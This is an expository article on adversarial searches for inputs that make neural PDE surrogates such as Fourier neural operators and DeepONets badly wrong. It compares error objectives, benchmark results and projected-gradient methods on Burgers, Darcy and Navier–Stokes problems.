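# Adversarial Search for Errors in Neural Surrogates of Partial Differential Equations

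## Neural PDE surrogates and what an adversarial search looks for

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates the rates at which some quantity changes in space and in time. Scientists and engineers use PDEs to describe heat spreading through metal, water seeping through rock and air moving over a wing. The equation alone has many solutions. To pick one out, the user specifies the initial condition (the state at the starting time), the boundary condition (what happens at the edge of the region), the coefficient field (the properties of the material at each point), the forcing (any outside source or push) and the geometry (the shape of the region). If the problem is well-posed, these data determine exactly one solution, which varies continuously with them.

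Few of these solutions have a formula, so people compute them with a numerical solver. The solver lays a grid or mesh over the region, turns the equation into a large set of algebraic equations for the values at the grid points, and solves them. The result is one field of numbers for a steady problem, or a sequence of fields for one that evolves in time. A finer grid makes the solution more accurate but takes longer to solve. This becomes an obstacle when a task, such as designing an airfoil, needs thousands of solutions for slightly different inputs.

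A neural surrogate is a network trained to imitate a numerical solver, usually because the network is faster. Below, x stands for the input data, G(x) for the solution returned by a trusted numerical method (the reference solver), and F(x) for the surrogate's prediction. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, timed their surrogate at 0.005 seconds for a fluid-flow problem on a 256 × 256 grid, against 2.2 seconds for the solver. They then used both to infer the starting state of a flow from sparse, noisy later measurements, which required 30,000 solutions. The surrogate took two and a half minutes and the solver more than 18 hours. Generating the training data and training the network took another 12 hours, so the surrogate was still faster overall, but by much less than the single-solution times suggest.

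An adversarial search looks for inputs x on which F(x) is badly wrong, instead of relying on a test set to include them.

### Three kinds of surrogate

Fourier neural operators and DeepONets are neural operators, which map one function to another. A computer stores a function as a list of values, so in practice, perturbing the input function means changing numbers in that list.

Li and colleagues built the Fourier neural operator (FNO) around one type of layer. A small network first turns the input value at each grid point y into a longer vector (32 or 64 numbers in their experiments), which gives a field v₀ with many channels. Four layers follow, each of which computes

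vₜ₊₁(y) = σ( W vₜ(y) + 𝓕⁻¹( R · 𝓕vₜ )(y) )

Here 𝓕 is the Fourier transform, which rewrites the field as a sum of waves. The layer keeps only the low-frequency waves, with a cutoff of 16 in one dimension and 12 per direction in two. It multiplies the channels of each kept wave by a learned matrix specific to that wave, stored in R, and transforms the result back with 𝓕⁻¹. It then adds the output of a second learned matrix W, applied at each point separately, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function σ. A small final network turns the channels into the predicted solution.

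Multiplying wave by wave this way is equivalent to a convolution, which is how the solution of a linear equation depends on its forcing when the coefficients are constant and the domain is periodic. Boullé and Townsend (2023), in *A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning*, point out that only this setting fully justifies the design; elsewhere it is an approximation that often works. W and σ put high frequencies back, so the cutoff is less severe than it looks. Li and colleagues found that truncating a Navier–Stokes solution at 20 modes gives about 2% error, while an FNO with 12 modes gets below 1%. More important for an adversarial search, changing a single grid value alters every Fourier coefficient of the input, so a local change can disturb the prediction everywhere.

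The DeepONet, which Lu and colleagues introduced, splits the work between two networks. The branch network takes the input function f at m fixed sensor points s₁, …, sₘ and produces p numbers. The trunk network takes a location y and also produces p numbers. The prediction is the sum of their products:

F(f)(y) = Σₖ bₖ( f(s₁), …, f(sₘ) ) · tₖ(y), for k = 1 to p

In effect, the trunk learns p basic shapes and the branch learns how much of each to mix in for a given input, so every prediction is a mixture of the same p shapes.

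A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a different sort of object, and the difference decides what anyone can search for. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, write the equation as ∂u/∂t + N[u] = 0, where N collects all the terms without a time derivative, and let a network u(t, y) stand for the solution. Automatic differentiation gives the derivatives of the network exactly, so they can compute the PDE residual

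r(t, y) = ∂u/∂t + N[u]

which is zero everywhere for an exact solution. Training minimizes the mean squared mismatch with the known initial and boundary values plus the mean of r² over a set of scattered points. In their Burgers example, 100 initial and boundary values and 10,000 scattered points were enough to bring a network of 3,021 parameters to an error of 0.067%, after about a minute of training.

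But that network solves one problem, with the initial condition −sin(πy) built into its training data. Its only inputs are a time and a position. For another initial condition one has to train another network, as Li and colleagues stress when they argue for neural operators. An ordinary PINN thus has no input function to perturb, and a search can only move through space and time, looking for points where the residual is large. (Some researchers add a residual term to the training loss of a DeepONet or an FNO. The result still takes a function as input, and one can attack it like any other neural operator.)

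### The benchmark problems

Most searches in this literature use three problems from Li and colleagues' paper. The errors are for that paper's FNOs on fresh test inputs.

| Problem | Equation | Map to learn | Average relative L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D Burgers | ∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂y = ν ∂²u/∂y², periodic | u at time 0 → u at time 1 | 1.4–1.6% |
| 2D Darcy flow | −∇·(a∇u) = 1 on the unit square, u = 0 on the edge | a → u | about 1% |
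| 2D Navier–Stokes | ∂w/∂t + v·∇w = νΔw + f, ∇·v = 0, periodic | w up to time 10 → w at later times | 0.9–16%, depending on viscosity and training data |

Burgers' equation is a simplified one-dimensional model of a viscous fluid. The initial field u steepens as it travels, and the viscosity ν smooths it out. Li and colleagues draw the initial fields from a Gaussian random field, which generates random smooth functions, and set ν = 0.1.

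Darcy flow describes the steady pressure u of a fluid in porous ground. The input is the permeability a, which takes only the values 3 and 12, arranged in random patches. The equation is linear in u, but the map from a to u is nonlinear. Darcy flow is the only one of the three equations that doesn't depend on time, so its solver needs little compute.

The Navier–Stokes problem follows the vorticity w (the local spin) of a flat, incompressible fluid with velocity v. Its difficulty depends heavily on the viscosity ν. At ν = 10⁻³, the best FNO has an error of 0.86%. At ν = 10⁻⁴, the best error is about 16% with 1,000 training examples and 8% with 10,000. At ν = 10⁻⁵, it is again about 16%, even though Li and colleagues shorten the forecast at low viscosity because the flow turns chaotic. A surrogate can therefore be rather inaccurate before any search begins, so a large error under attack means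 less there than for Darcy flow.

Later papers use the same equations with different settings, so their results are rarely comparable. Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, runs Burgers' equation at ν = 10⁻² and 10⁻³, where the fronts are much steeper, and had trouble training an accurate DeepONet at the lower value. Sun's Navier–Stokes surrogate takes ten frames of vorticity and predicts the next ten, but Sun measures the error only on the last frame. For Darcy flow, Sun allows only swaps between the values 3 and 12, so that a perturbed input is still a valid two-material map.

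### What an average leaves open

The errors in the table are relative L2 errors. For one input this is

‖F(x) − G(x)‖ / ‖G(x)‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squares over the grid. Papers then average it over the test inputs. Boullé and Townsend put the usual range for good neural operators at 1% to 10%.

That figure averages over grid points and over test inputs, and either average can hide a failure. Suppose a field has the value 1 at each of 10,000 grid points. A prediction that is exact at 9,999 of them and off by 1 at the last has a relative L2 error of 1%, although its error at that point is 100%. Li and colleagues test on 200 inputs, so a mean error of 1% could come from 199 perfect predictions and one with a 200% error. The mean also gives no bound on the error for inputs outside the test set.

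A bigger test set also helps little if its inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. Boullé and Townsend note that researchers usually draw both from the same random process, so both lie in practically the same low-dimensional family of functions. They cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which a DeepONet handled inputs smoother than its training data, but its error grew on rougher ones.

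Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, show how wide the gap can be even in one dimension. They trained a network on 1,000 evenly spread samples of an explicit wiggly function. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. They also prove a lower bound on the number of samples that any training method needs in order to guarantee a small error at every input, if all it knows is that the target is some network with d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d and weights of size at most c. For a guaranteed accuracy of 1/1024 the number is at least

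2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

With 15 inputs, 7 layers and c = 2, this bound exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. It holds even if each sample is chosen using the results of earlier ones. The number of samples needed for a small average squared error grows only polynomially with d.

The theorem implies that a small average error, over any practical number of samples, does not in general guarantee a small worst-case error. It does not prove that an FNO for Darcy flow must have inputs with very large errors, because it concerns the hardest target in a very large class. The solution maps of PDEs have a lot of structure, and Berner and colleagues leave open the possibility that a training method might exploit it.

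The average may be enough for a rough forecast of many similar flows, but three groups of users need more.

A digital twin is a running computer model of a particular installation, fed by its sensors. Engineers have begun to put neural operators inside digital twins used to monitor plants. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) study surrogates for a heat exchanger of a kind relevant to advanced nuclear reactors. Each surrogate takes 102 numbers (inlet velocity, inlet temperature and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall) and predicts pressure and velocity across 3,977 mesh points. On ordinary test data the errors are 1.3% to 1.5%. After changing a few of the 102 numbers within physical limits, they report errors of 37% to 63%, depending on the architecture. Such figures measure surrogate error only if the predictions are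 compared with the true solution for the altered inputs, and this condition applies to every result of this type. Bad inputs can also occur without an attacker. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) list sensor noise and calibration drift as possible causes alongside deliberate manipulation.

Designers are more exposed to a surrogate's errors because their own work is already a search. An optimizer that tries thousands of wing shapes on a surrogate and keeps the one with the least predicted drag will favor shapes whose predicted drag is too low. It may therefore find inputs where the surrogate is wrong, even though nobody intends an attack.

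In safety verification, a claim must hold for every permitted operating condition. Suppose a surrogate predicts a peak temperature of 480 degrees over the permitted range and the limit is 500. The claim holds only if the surrogate never underestimates the peak by more than 20 degrees anywhere in that range, which a mean error of 2 degrees does not guarantee.

### From wrong labels to wrong solutions

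The idea of searching for bad inputs comes from image classification. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a network mislabel it with high confidence. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. The standard way to find one is to take an image x with the correct label y and search for a perturbation δ, of size at most ε, that maximizes the classifier's loss on (x + δ, y). The size of δ can be measured as the largest change to any single pixel, the total change, or the number of pixels changed.

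The search method depends on what the searcher can access. In a white-box search, the searcher has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each input value. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows these gradients to increase the loss. In a black-box search, the searcher can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Roy and colleagues use black-box search because industrial surrogates are often proprietary. With PDEs, unlike in image classification, it also matters whether the searcher can run the reference solver on the altered input, or even differentiate through it.

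Adesoji and Chen (2022) applied the method to PDEs in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*, which was, to their knowledge, the first adversarial study of FNOs. They ran white-box PGD on all three benchmark problems and used the solver's output as ground truth.

Transferring adversarial search from image classification to PDE surrogates is less straightforward than it looks, because the solution of a PDE is supposed to change when its input does. A cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat, so any change of label is an error. In Darcy flow, however, multiplying the permeability a by 1.1 everywhere reduces the pressure u by a factor of 1.1. If a surrogate was exact before this change and its prediction stayed the same, it would look stable but be wrong by 10%. In a chaotic Navier–Stokes flow, a tiny change to the initial vorticity can greatly change the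 true solution, and an accurate surrogate's prediction has to change just as much.

Sun puts the requirement in terms of derivatives. For a small perturbation δ,

F(x+δ) − G(x+δ) ≈ [F(x) − G(x)] + [DF(x) − DG(x)] δ

where DF and DG describe how strongly the surrogate and the solver respond to their inputs. A large DF is harmless as long as DG matches it. The error on the perturbed problem grows when the two responses differ, and this can happen in either direction: the prediction may swing while the true solution barely moves, which is the case that Roy, Chakraborty and Alam illustrate, or the true solution may move while the prediction lags behind. A search that only rewards movement of the prediction can find the first kind of failure, has no reason to find the second, and will also flag perfectly correct responses as failures. This is why the choice of which error to maximize, among three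 that are in use, comes before any choice of search method.

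## Choosing the error to maximize

Three objectives measure the distance between the surrogate's prediction for the perturbed input, F(x+δ), and a second field: the surrogate's prediction for the original input x, the true solution for x, or the true solution for x+δ. A fourth objective substitutes F(x+δ) into the equation and measures the residual, so it needs no second field.

| Objective | Quantity to maximize | What each evaluation needs | Value for a perfect surrogate |
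|---|---|---|---|
| Output-change | ‖F(x+δ) − F(x)‖ | the surrogate | ‖G(x+δ) − G(x)‖ |
| Fixed-reference | ‖F(x+δ) − G(x)‖ | the surrogate and one stored solution | ‖G(x+δ) − G(x)‖ |
| Solver-referenced | ‖F(x+δ) − G(x+δ)‖ | the surrogate and a new solution each time | 0 |
| Residual | size of the PDE residual of F(x+δ), plus any boundary and initial mismatch | the surrogate and the equation | 0, up to discretization |

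A perfect surrogate (F = G everywhere) has no errors to find, so an objective that measures error should be zero for every δ. As Sun notes, the solver-referenced objective is zero in this case, while the output-change and fixed-reference objectives both equal the distance the true solution moves. A search that maximizes either of those two will still return a perturbation with a large score for a perfect surrogate.

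How misleading these scores are depends on the problem. By the triangle inequality, the fixed-reference score differs from the true error by at most ‖G(x+δ) − G(x)‖, and the output-change score differs from the fixed-reference score by at most the error on the original input, ‖F(x) − G(x)‖. Both scores therefore approximate the true error well when the perturbation barely changes the true solution and the surrogate is accurate on the original input. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* assumes the first condition when it illustrates the problem, but even in a well-posed PDE, a small change in the data can change the solution considerably. When Sun linearized the Burgers solver at five inputs with ν = 10⁻³, a small perturbation in the most sensitive direction changed the true solution by about 4.1 times the perturbation's size.

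The residual objective needs some care too. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StablePDENet*, write it as a weighted sum of mean squared residuals, one each for the equation, the boundary condition and the initial condition. Their simplest example is the Poisson equation −u″ = f on an interval, with u = 0 at both ends and the source f as the surrogate's input. At a perturbed source, the residual of the equation is

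−F(f+δ)″ − (f+δ)

The second term has to contain δ, because with the unperturbed f, a perfect surrogate would have a residual of δ instead of zero. This would be another form of the fixed-reference mistake. Huang and colleagues avoid it by evaluating every term at the perturbed input.

The qualifier "up to discretization" is needed because a numerical solution satisfies the PDE only approximately. If the residual uses a different approximation of the derivatives than the solver does, even the solver's own output will have a small nonzero residual.

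A bigger obstacle is that some surrogates don't return enough to compute a residual. Sun's Burgers surrogate returns only the final state, which doesn't determine ∂u/∂t. Dividing the total change by the elapsed time gives the average rate over the interval, which can't replace the rate at the end. The Darcy flow equation has no time derivative, so one predicted pressure field and the matching permeability are enough to compute its residual.

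### A worked example

The heat equation ∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂y² on a circle of circumference 2π can be solved by hand. Each wave sin(ky) keeps its shape, and after time t its amplitude is multiplied by exp(−νk²t). With ν = 0.1 and t = 1, this factor is 0.905 for sin(y) and 0.082 for sin(5y).

Suppose a surrogate predicts the state at t = 1 exactly, except that it only halves the sin(5y) component. The original input contains no sin(5y), so its prediction for that input is exact. The search may add either 0.1 sin(y) or 0.1 sin(5y) to the input.

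| Perturbation | Change in the prediction | Change in the true solution | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 sin(y) | 0.0905 | 0.0905 | 0 |
| 0.1 sin(5y) | 0.0500 | 0.0082 | 0.0418 |

The output-change search picks sin(y), which changes the prediction by 0.0905, compared with 0.05 for sin(5y). The fixed-reference search also picks sin(y), because its scores are the same when F(x) = G(x). Both return an input on which the surrogate is exactly right. The solver-referenced search picks sin(5y), where the prediction changes about six times as much as it should.

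Giving the output-change search more waves to choose from would not help it find errors. A constant shift (factor 1), sin(y) (0.905) and sin(2y) (0.670) all change the prediction more than sin(5y) does, and the surrogate is exact for all three. The objective ranks waves by how strongly the surrogate responds, so here it favors waves that the surrogate predicts correctly.

The output-change score also misses errors that occur when the surrogate fails to respond to a perturbation that changes the true solution. If the surrogate ignored sin(2y), adding 0.1 sin(2y) to the input would change the true solution by 0.067 but leave the prediction unchanged, so the score would be zero despite the error.

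The residual does better, provided the surrogate returns the whole history up to t = 1. If the surrogate's sin(5y) component decays at a constant rate to half its initial size at t = 1, that rate is 0.693. The correct rate is 2.5, so the residual at the start has height 0.1 × (2.5 − 0.693) = 0.18. For sin(y) the residual is zero. A search that maximizes the residual therefore picks sin(5y), the right wave, without solving the equation.

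### What happened on the benchmarks

Sun compared the objectives on trained FNOs for the three standard problems. Within each problem, every objective got the same inputs, budget and number of gradient steps. Sun then scored every result by its true error, measured against the solver's output at the perturbed input.

For Burgers' equation, Sun used 50 inputs and 100 steps at ν = 10⁻³, and limited the L2 norm of the perturbation to ε. The Darcy searches used 20 inputs and 100 steps, and could switch up to K cells of an 85 × 85 grid between the two permeabilities. The Navier–Stokes searches used 20 inputs and 50 steps at ν = 10⁻⁵, and perturbed the initial vorticity on a 256 × 256 grid. The table gives the mean true error at the smallest and largest budget for each problem.

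| Problem and budget | Output-change | Fixed-reference | Solver-referenced | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, ε = 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 | – |
| Burgers, ε = 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 | – |
| Darcy, K = 100 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| Darcy, K = 875 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.025 |
| Navier–Stokes, ε = 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 | – |
| Navier–Stokes, ε = 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 | – |

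The numbers are comparable only within a row. The Burgers entries are sums of squared errors over the 1,024 grid points, and the others are norms.

The solver-referenced search has the highest mean in every row. It also wins on all 50 individual inputs for Burgers at every budget, and on 18 of 20 for Navier–Stokes at the largest budget. Its lead is least consistent for Darcy flow with 100 switched cells, where it wins on 14 of 20 inputs. With 875 switched cells, about an eighth of the grid, it wins on all 20.

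The Burgers result is worse for the two weaker objectives than it appears in the table. Before any perturbation, the same 50 inputs had a mean error of 0.105. The output-change and fixed-reference searches ended below that at all five budgets Sun tried, so on average they found inputs on which the surrogate was slightly more accurate. Increasing the budget eightfold did not help, and the fixed-reference result fell steadily as the budget grew. The solver-referenced error rose from 0.131 to 0.726 over the same range. Measured as a norm, the final error is about 2.6 times the original. The surrogate's relative L2 error on ordinary test inputs is 1.8%, so the search raised it to roughly 5%, a real but moderate loss of accuracy.

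Sun's measurements of local sensitivity suggest why the weaker objectives fail here. Sun computed the input direction that produces the largest response in each of the surrogate F, the solver G and the error F − G. At ν = 10⁻³, the directions for F and G are almost the same, with an alignment of 0.996 (1 means identical), but the alignment between F and F − G is only 0.22. A search that maximizes the change in the prediction therefore follows a direction that also changes the true solution.

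The difference in size is greatest at the easier viscosity, ν = 10⁻², where a perturbation changes the surrogate's output by at most 1.38 times its own size, the solver's output by at most 1.37 times, and the error by at most 0.037 times. So almost all of the output change that a search can produce there is correct behavior.

The directions also differ in frequency, much as in the heat example. At ν = 10⁻² the surrogate and the solver respond most to the longest waves, with half the energy of their leading directions at wave number 2 or below. For the error, the corresponding wave number is 80 in the leading direction and above 230 in the next three. Viscosity wipes out such short waves long before t = 1, so practically any response to them is an error. (At ν = 10⁻³ the difference in frequency is much smaller.)

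Looking for large responses might be a reasonable way to find errors in a poorly trained surrogate, since most of its response to a perturbation may be wrong. For a DeepONet at ν = 10⁻², Sun found that the surrogate's most sensitive direction nearly matched the error's (0.985) and bore little relation to the solver's (0.125). Even so, in the DeepONet examples that Sun shows, only the solver-referenced search maximized the true error.

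The Navier–Stokes results also fit the Burgers pattern less neatly. The increases that Sun lists imply an average error of about 60 before the search. At ε = 8, the output-change and fixed-reference searches barely raised this error, while the solver-referenced search doubled it. But at the largest budget, the output-change search reached an error of 191, about three times the original. For Navier–Stokes, the surrogate does seem more vulnerable on inputs where it is more sensitive. Across the 20 inputs, the correlation between the surrogate's own largest local response and the damage done by a solver-referenced search was 0.69 to 0.80, depending on the budget. For Burgers, across six trained surrogates with 25 inputs each, the same correlation was between −0.27 and 0.02. Whether the output-change objective is a usable guide therefore depends on the equation, and checking this requires a solver.

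In the Darcy experiments, maximizing the residual gives a result of about 0.0245 whether the search may switch 100 cells or 875. Unlike the output-change objective, the residual is zero for a perfect surrogate, but this alone did not make it a good objective. Sun's explanation is that a prediction can satisfy the equation fairly well locally and still be far from the true solution. The reverse probably matters too. The residual contains second derivatives, so fine detail near the edges of the switched cells can raise it a lot without changing the pressure much.

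### Using only part of the solver

Some methods compromise between a fixed reference and a full solver-referenced search. The oldest replaces the true solution with the stored solution for the nearest input. Adesoji and Chen introduced it because their solver needed a full field, but they had trained their Burgers and Darcy FNOs on thinned grids that kept every eighth point. A perturbed thinned field does not determine a unique full field to solve. They therefore generated 5,000 random full fields for Burgers and 10,000 for Darcy flow, thinned them all, and picked the one whose thinned version was closest to the perturbed input. They used the solver's output for that field as the true solution.

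This adds another error, ‖G(b) − G(x+δ)‖, where b is the stand-in. Adesoji and Chen acknowledge that the perturbed input can be very different from b. The gap tends to widen with the budget, because b comes from a set of ordinary random fields and the search moves away from them. Part of the rise in their measured error may therefore come from the reference, and their results give some support for this. The mean squared error grew faster than the budget for Burgers and Darcy flow, but more slowly than the budget for Navier–Stokes, where they could run the solver on the perturbed input itself. They name this exact reference as one possible reason for the slower growth.

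A stored solution guides the search only slightly better than a fixed one. On Burgers' equation at ε = 1, Sun tested collections of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 solutions, which gave true errors of 0.166, 0.169 and 0.185. All three are above the original 0.105, but storing a hundred times as many solutions raised the true error by only 12%, and the full solver-referenced search reached 0.726. On Darcy flow, the largest collection did no better than the smallest.

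The second compromise runs the solver afresh at every step but leaves it out of the gradient. Writing e for the current error F(x+δ) − G(x+δ), the gradient of half its squared norm is

(DF − DG)ᵀ e

where ᵀ marks the transpose, which carries a change in the output back to the input. Dropping the solver's part leaves DFᵀ e. The search then has the correct value of the error at each step, but computes its direction as if the true solution stood still.

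On Burgers' equation at ε = 1, this variant reached a true error of only 0.087, the lowest of all the objectives Sun tried and again below the error before the search. It was also the weakest objective on Darcy flow at every budget.

A search can reduce the error it is meant to increase if its gradient ignores how the true solution changes with the input. Suppose that, for the heat equation, the input is sin(y) and the surrogate multiplies it by 0.895 instead of the correct 0.905. The predicted amplitude is then too low by 0.010. A search that ignores the change in the true solution tries to lower the prediction further by subtracting 0.1 sin(y) from the input. The predicted amplitude falls to 0.8055, but the true amplitude also falls, to 0.8145, so the error shrinks to 0.009. Following the full gradient, the search would instead add 0.1 sin(y), which raises the error to 0.011. A fixed-reference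 search also subtracts 0.1 sin(y), but it measures the error against the old solution, so the error appears to grow to almost 0.1. A similar effect probably explains why three different searches on Burgers' equation ended with a smaller error than they started with.

The full gradient isn't always best either, as one Navier–Stokes result shows. Sun's surrogate takes ten frames as input, and the search perturbs the first. The solver computes the other nine from it, along with the later frame used as the reference. The solver therefore affects the objective through all of these computed frames, and Sun could remove their contributions from the gradient one at a time. At ε = 8, the full gradient gave the largest error on all 20 inputs. At ε = 64, it did so on only 3. A variant that ignored the solver's influence through frames 1 to 5 reached a mean of 329.9, compared with 324.6 for the full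 gradient.

The difference in means is small next to the spread of more than 60 between inputs, but losing on 17 of 20 inputs is unlikely to be chance. The likely reason is that a gradient describes the error only near the current input. In a chaotic flow, a search over a large budget has many chances to end on a lower peak, and an incomplete gradient may happen to lead to a higher one. Both searches maximized the same quantity, ‖F(x+δ) − G(x+δ)‖, so the result doesn't favor a different objective. It means that even the best search in such a comparison gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

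### When a cheaper objective makes sense

The solver-referenced objective can be slow to compute. On a batch of 50 Burgers inputs, Sun measured 0.008 seconds per step for the output-change objective, 0.17 seconds when the solver's output was included, and 0.63 seconds when its gradient was included as well. The full version took about 76 times as long as the output-change objective. On Darcy flow, whose solver is fast, it took less than twice as long.

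Speed alone is a weak reason to choose a faster objective. In the time a solver-referenced search takes 100 steps on Burgers' equation, an output-change search could take more than 7,000, but the extra steps would only more thoroughly maximize the output change, which is the wrong quantity.

Lack of access is a better reason. An auditor may have only the surrogate, as can happen with proprietary industrial models like those in the heat-exchanger study. In other cases, there may be a solver but no way to compute its gradients. Estimating them by nudging each input value up and down takes 131,072 solver runs per search step on a 256 × 256 grid. The search can still use the solver without its gradient, with the drawback just described, or apply a black-box method to the solver-referenced objective. If there is no solver to run but the equation is known, the residual can be computed for any surrogate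 that returns enough of the solution. Huang and colleagues use it to search for bad inputs during training without any solved examples.

Mathematics can sometimes replace the solver. Rearranging the triangle inequality gives

‖F(x+δ) − G(x+δ)‖ ≥ ‖F(x+δ) − F(x)‖ − ‖F(x) − G(x)‖ − ‖G(x+δ) − G(x)‖

The first term on the right is the output change, and the second is the known error on the original input. The third, the change in the true solution, has a proven upper limit for some equations. Under the heat equation, for example, a perturbation never grows. If a perturbation of size 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.3, and the original error was 0.01, then the surrogate's error on the perturbed problem must be at least 0.3 − 0.01 − 0.1 = 0.19, which we can calculate without solving that problem. The argument works only for failures in which the prediction moves too much, and only where the limit is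 tight enough to keep the result above zero.

Sometimes the user cares about sensitivity itself. An operator whose control system acts on a surrogate's output may want to know how far a small sensor fault could move that output, whether or not the change is physically correct. The output-change objective measures this directly, but calling the change an error requires further evidence.

Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define stability by a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. But they want the surrogate to match the true solution's response, so where the PDE is itself sensitive, they reject the common practice of penalizing ‖F(x+δ) − F(x)‖. They instead measure how much the residual changes between x and x+δ, relative to the size of δ. A surrogate that responds strongly and correctly has zero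 residual for both inputs, so it is not penalized.

### Scoring the result

The score should be ‖F(x+δ) − G(x+δ)‖, with the solver run at the perturbed input, whatever objective guides the search. This is practical even when a solver-referenced search is not, because it requires only one solution per finished search and no gradients. In Sun's Burgers setup, solving 50 perturbed problems takes about 0.16 seconds, a quarter of the time for one step of the full search.

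That score should be reported with the error on the original input. In one search on Burgers' equation, the true error went from 0.105 to 0.099, and the final value alone would not show that it had fallen. If the score is a relative error, the absolute error should be reported too, since a search can also raise the relative error by making the true solution small.

The solver also needs checking, because a solver-referenced search maximizes disagreement and will find errors in the solver G as readily as errors in the surrogate F. Such searches tend to find short waves, which a coarse grid handles worst. Solving the perturbed problem again on a finer grid shows whether G or F is wrong. Without any solution of the perturbed problem, a large output change or residual shows only that an input is worth testing.

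## Gradient search with access to the network and the solver

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual white-box method, can maximize any of these objectives. (Despite its name, the search climbs.) Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the standard version for image classifiers, and it carries over to PDE surrogates almost unchanged:

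1. Choose a starting perturbation δ, either zero or a random one within the budget ε.
2. Run the surrogate on x + δ, along with the solver if the objective needs it, and compute the gradient g of the objective with respect to every input value.
3. Move δ a short distance α in the direction that raises the objective fastest.
4. If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that doesn't.
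5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from other random perturbations, and keep the best result.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on how the searcher measures the size of δ. If the budget limits the largest change to any single grid value, each value can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so every value should move as far as it can. The step is then α · sign(g), which moves each value up or down by the same amount, and the projection clips each change to the range from −ε to ε. If the budget limits the L2 norm, the step is α · g/‖g‖, which moves values with larger gradients more, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε. Sun mostly uses the L2 version because its smoother perturbations are more plausible as initial conditions. Huang and colleagues restrict their L2 search further by building δ from a fixed number of eigenmodes (basic wave shapes) and using PGD to change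 only the amplitudes.

Darcy flow needs a different step because its permeability can only be 3 or 12. Sun multiplies the gradient at each cell by the change that a switch would make, +9 or −9, to estimate how much the switch would raise the objective. The search adds up these estimates over successive steps and switches the cells with the largest positive totals, up to the limit K. Each estimate is crude because a change of 9 is too large for the gradient to predict its effect accurately. But the search recomputes the gradient after every round of switches, and the solver receives only valid maps.

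Restarts help because the objective can have many local peaks. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, reports that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against networks trained to resist attack.

With the output-change objective, a random start is a necessity. The gradient of ½‖F(x+δ) − F(x)‖² is

DF(x+δ)ᵀ [ F(x+δ) − F(x) ]

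At δ = 0 the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. Sun therefore starts from a tiny nonzero perturbation. Close to x, each plain gradient step multiplies δ by roughly I + α DFᵀDF, where I is the identity matrix. This turns δ toward the direction in which the surrogate responds most strongly, whether or not that response is correct.

A solver-referenced search can usually start at zero perturbation because the surrogate is already slightly wrong on the original input. But in the heat-equation example the surrogate was exact on that input, so this search would also have been stuck. Starting either search from a random perturbation avoids the problem.

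### The direction in which the error grows

Write e = F(x) − G(x) for the current error and J = DF − DG for the difference between the two local responses. A small perturbation h changes the error to about e + Jh. Half the squared error then becomes

½‖e + Jh‖² = ½‖e‖² + ⟨e, Jh⟩ + ½‖Jh‖²

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product. For a small enough h, the last term is negligible. The middle term equals ⟨Jᵀe, h⟩, so the gradient is

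g = Jᵀe = (DF − DG)ᵀ (F(x) − G(x))

(For functions instead of lists of grid values, the transpose becomes an adjoint, which mathematicians write as (DF − DG)*.)

The dot product of g with a perturbation h of length ε is largest when h points along g, where it equals ε‖g‖. For small ε, the worst-case increase in half the squared error is therefore about ε‖g‖, caused by the perturbation εg/‖g‖. Sun calls ‖g‖ the Jacobian-error norm and proposes it as a local measure of robustness because it requires only one gradient computation, not a multi-step search.

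A more familiar choice would be the top singular vector of J, the direction v₁ that maximizes ‖Jh‖. This is the perturbation that changes the error field the most, but a large change can push the error sideways or even toward zero. The singular value decomposition makes the difference exact. It pairs perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … with perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, so that J turns vᵢ into σᵢuᵢ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. In these terms

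g = σ₁⟨e, u₁⟩v₁ + σ₂⟨e, u₂⟩v₂ + …

The weight of each direction depends on its strength σᵢ and on how much of the present error already lies along uᵢ. Suppose σ₁ = 2, σ₂ = 1 and e = 0.1u₁ + u₂, so the error has length 1.005. A step of 0.1 along v₁ raises the length to 1.044. The same step along v₂ raises it to 1.105, even though J amplifies v₂ only half as much, and a step along g raises it slightly more, to 1.107.

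With a larger budget, the term ½‖Jh‖² is no longer negligible, and it is larger along v₁ than along v₂. In this example, v₁ overtakes v₂ at a step length of about 0.53. So g is the best direction only for small perturbations, and PGD has to recompute it at each step.

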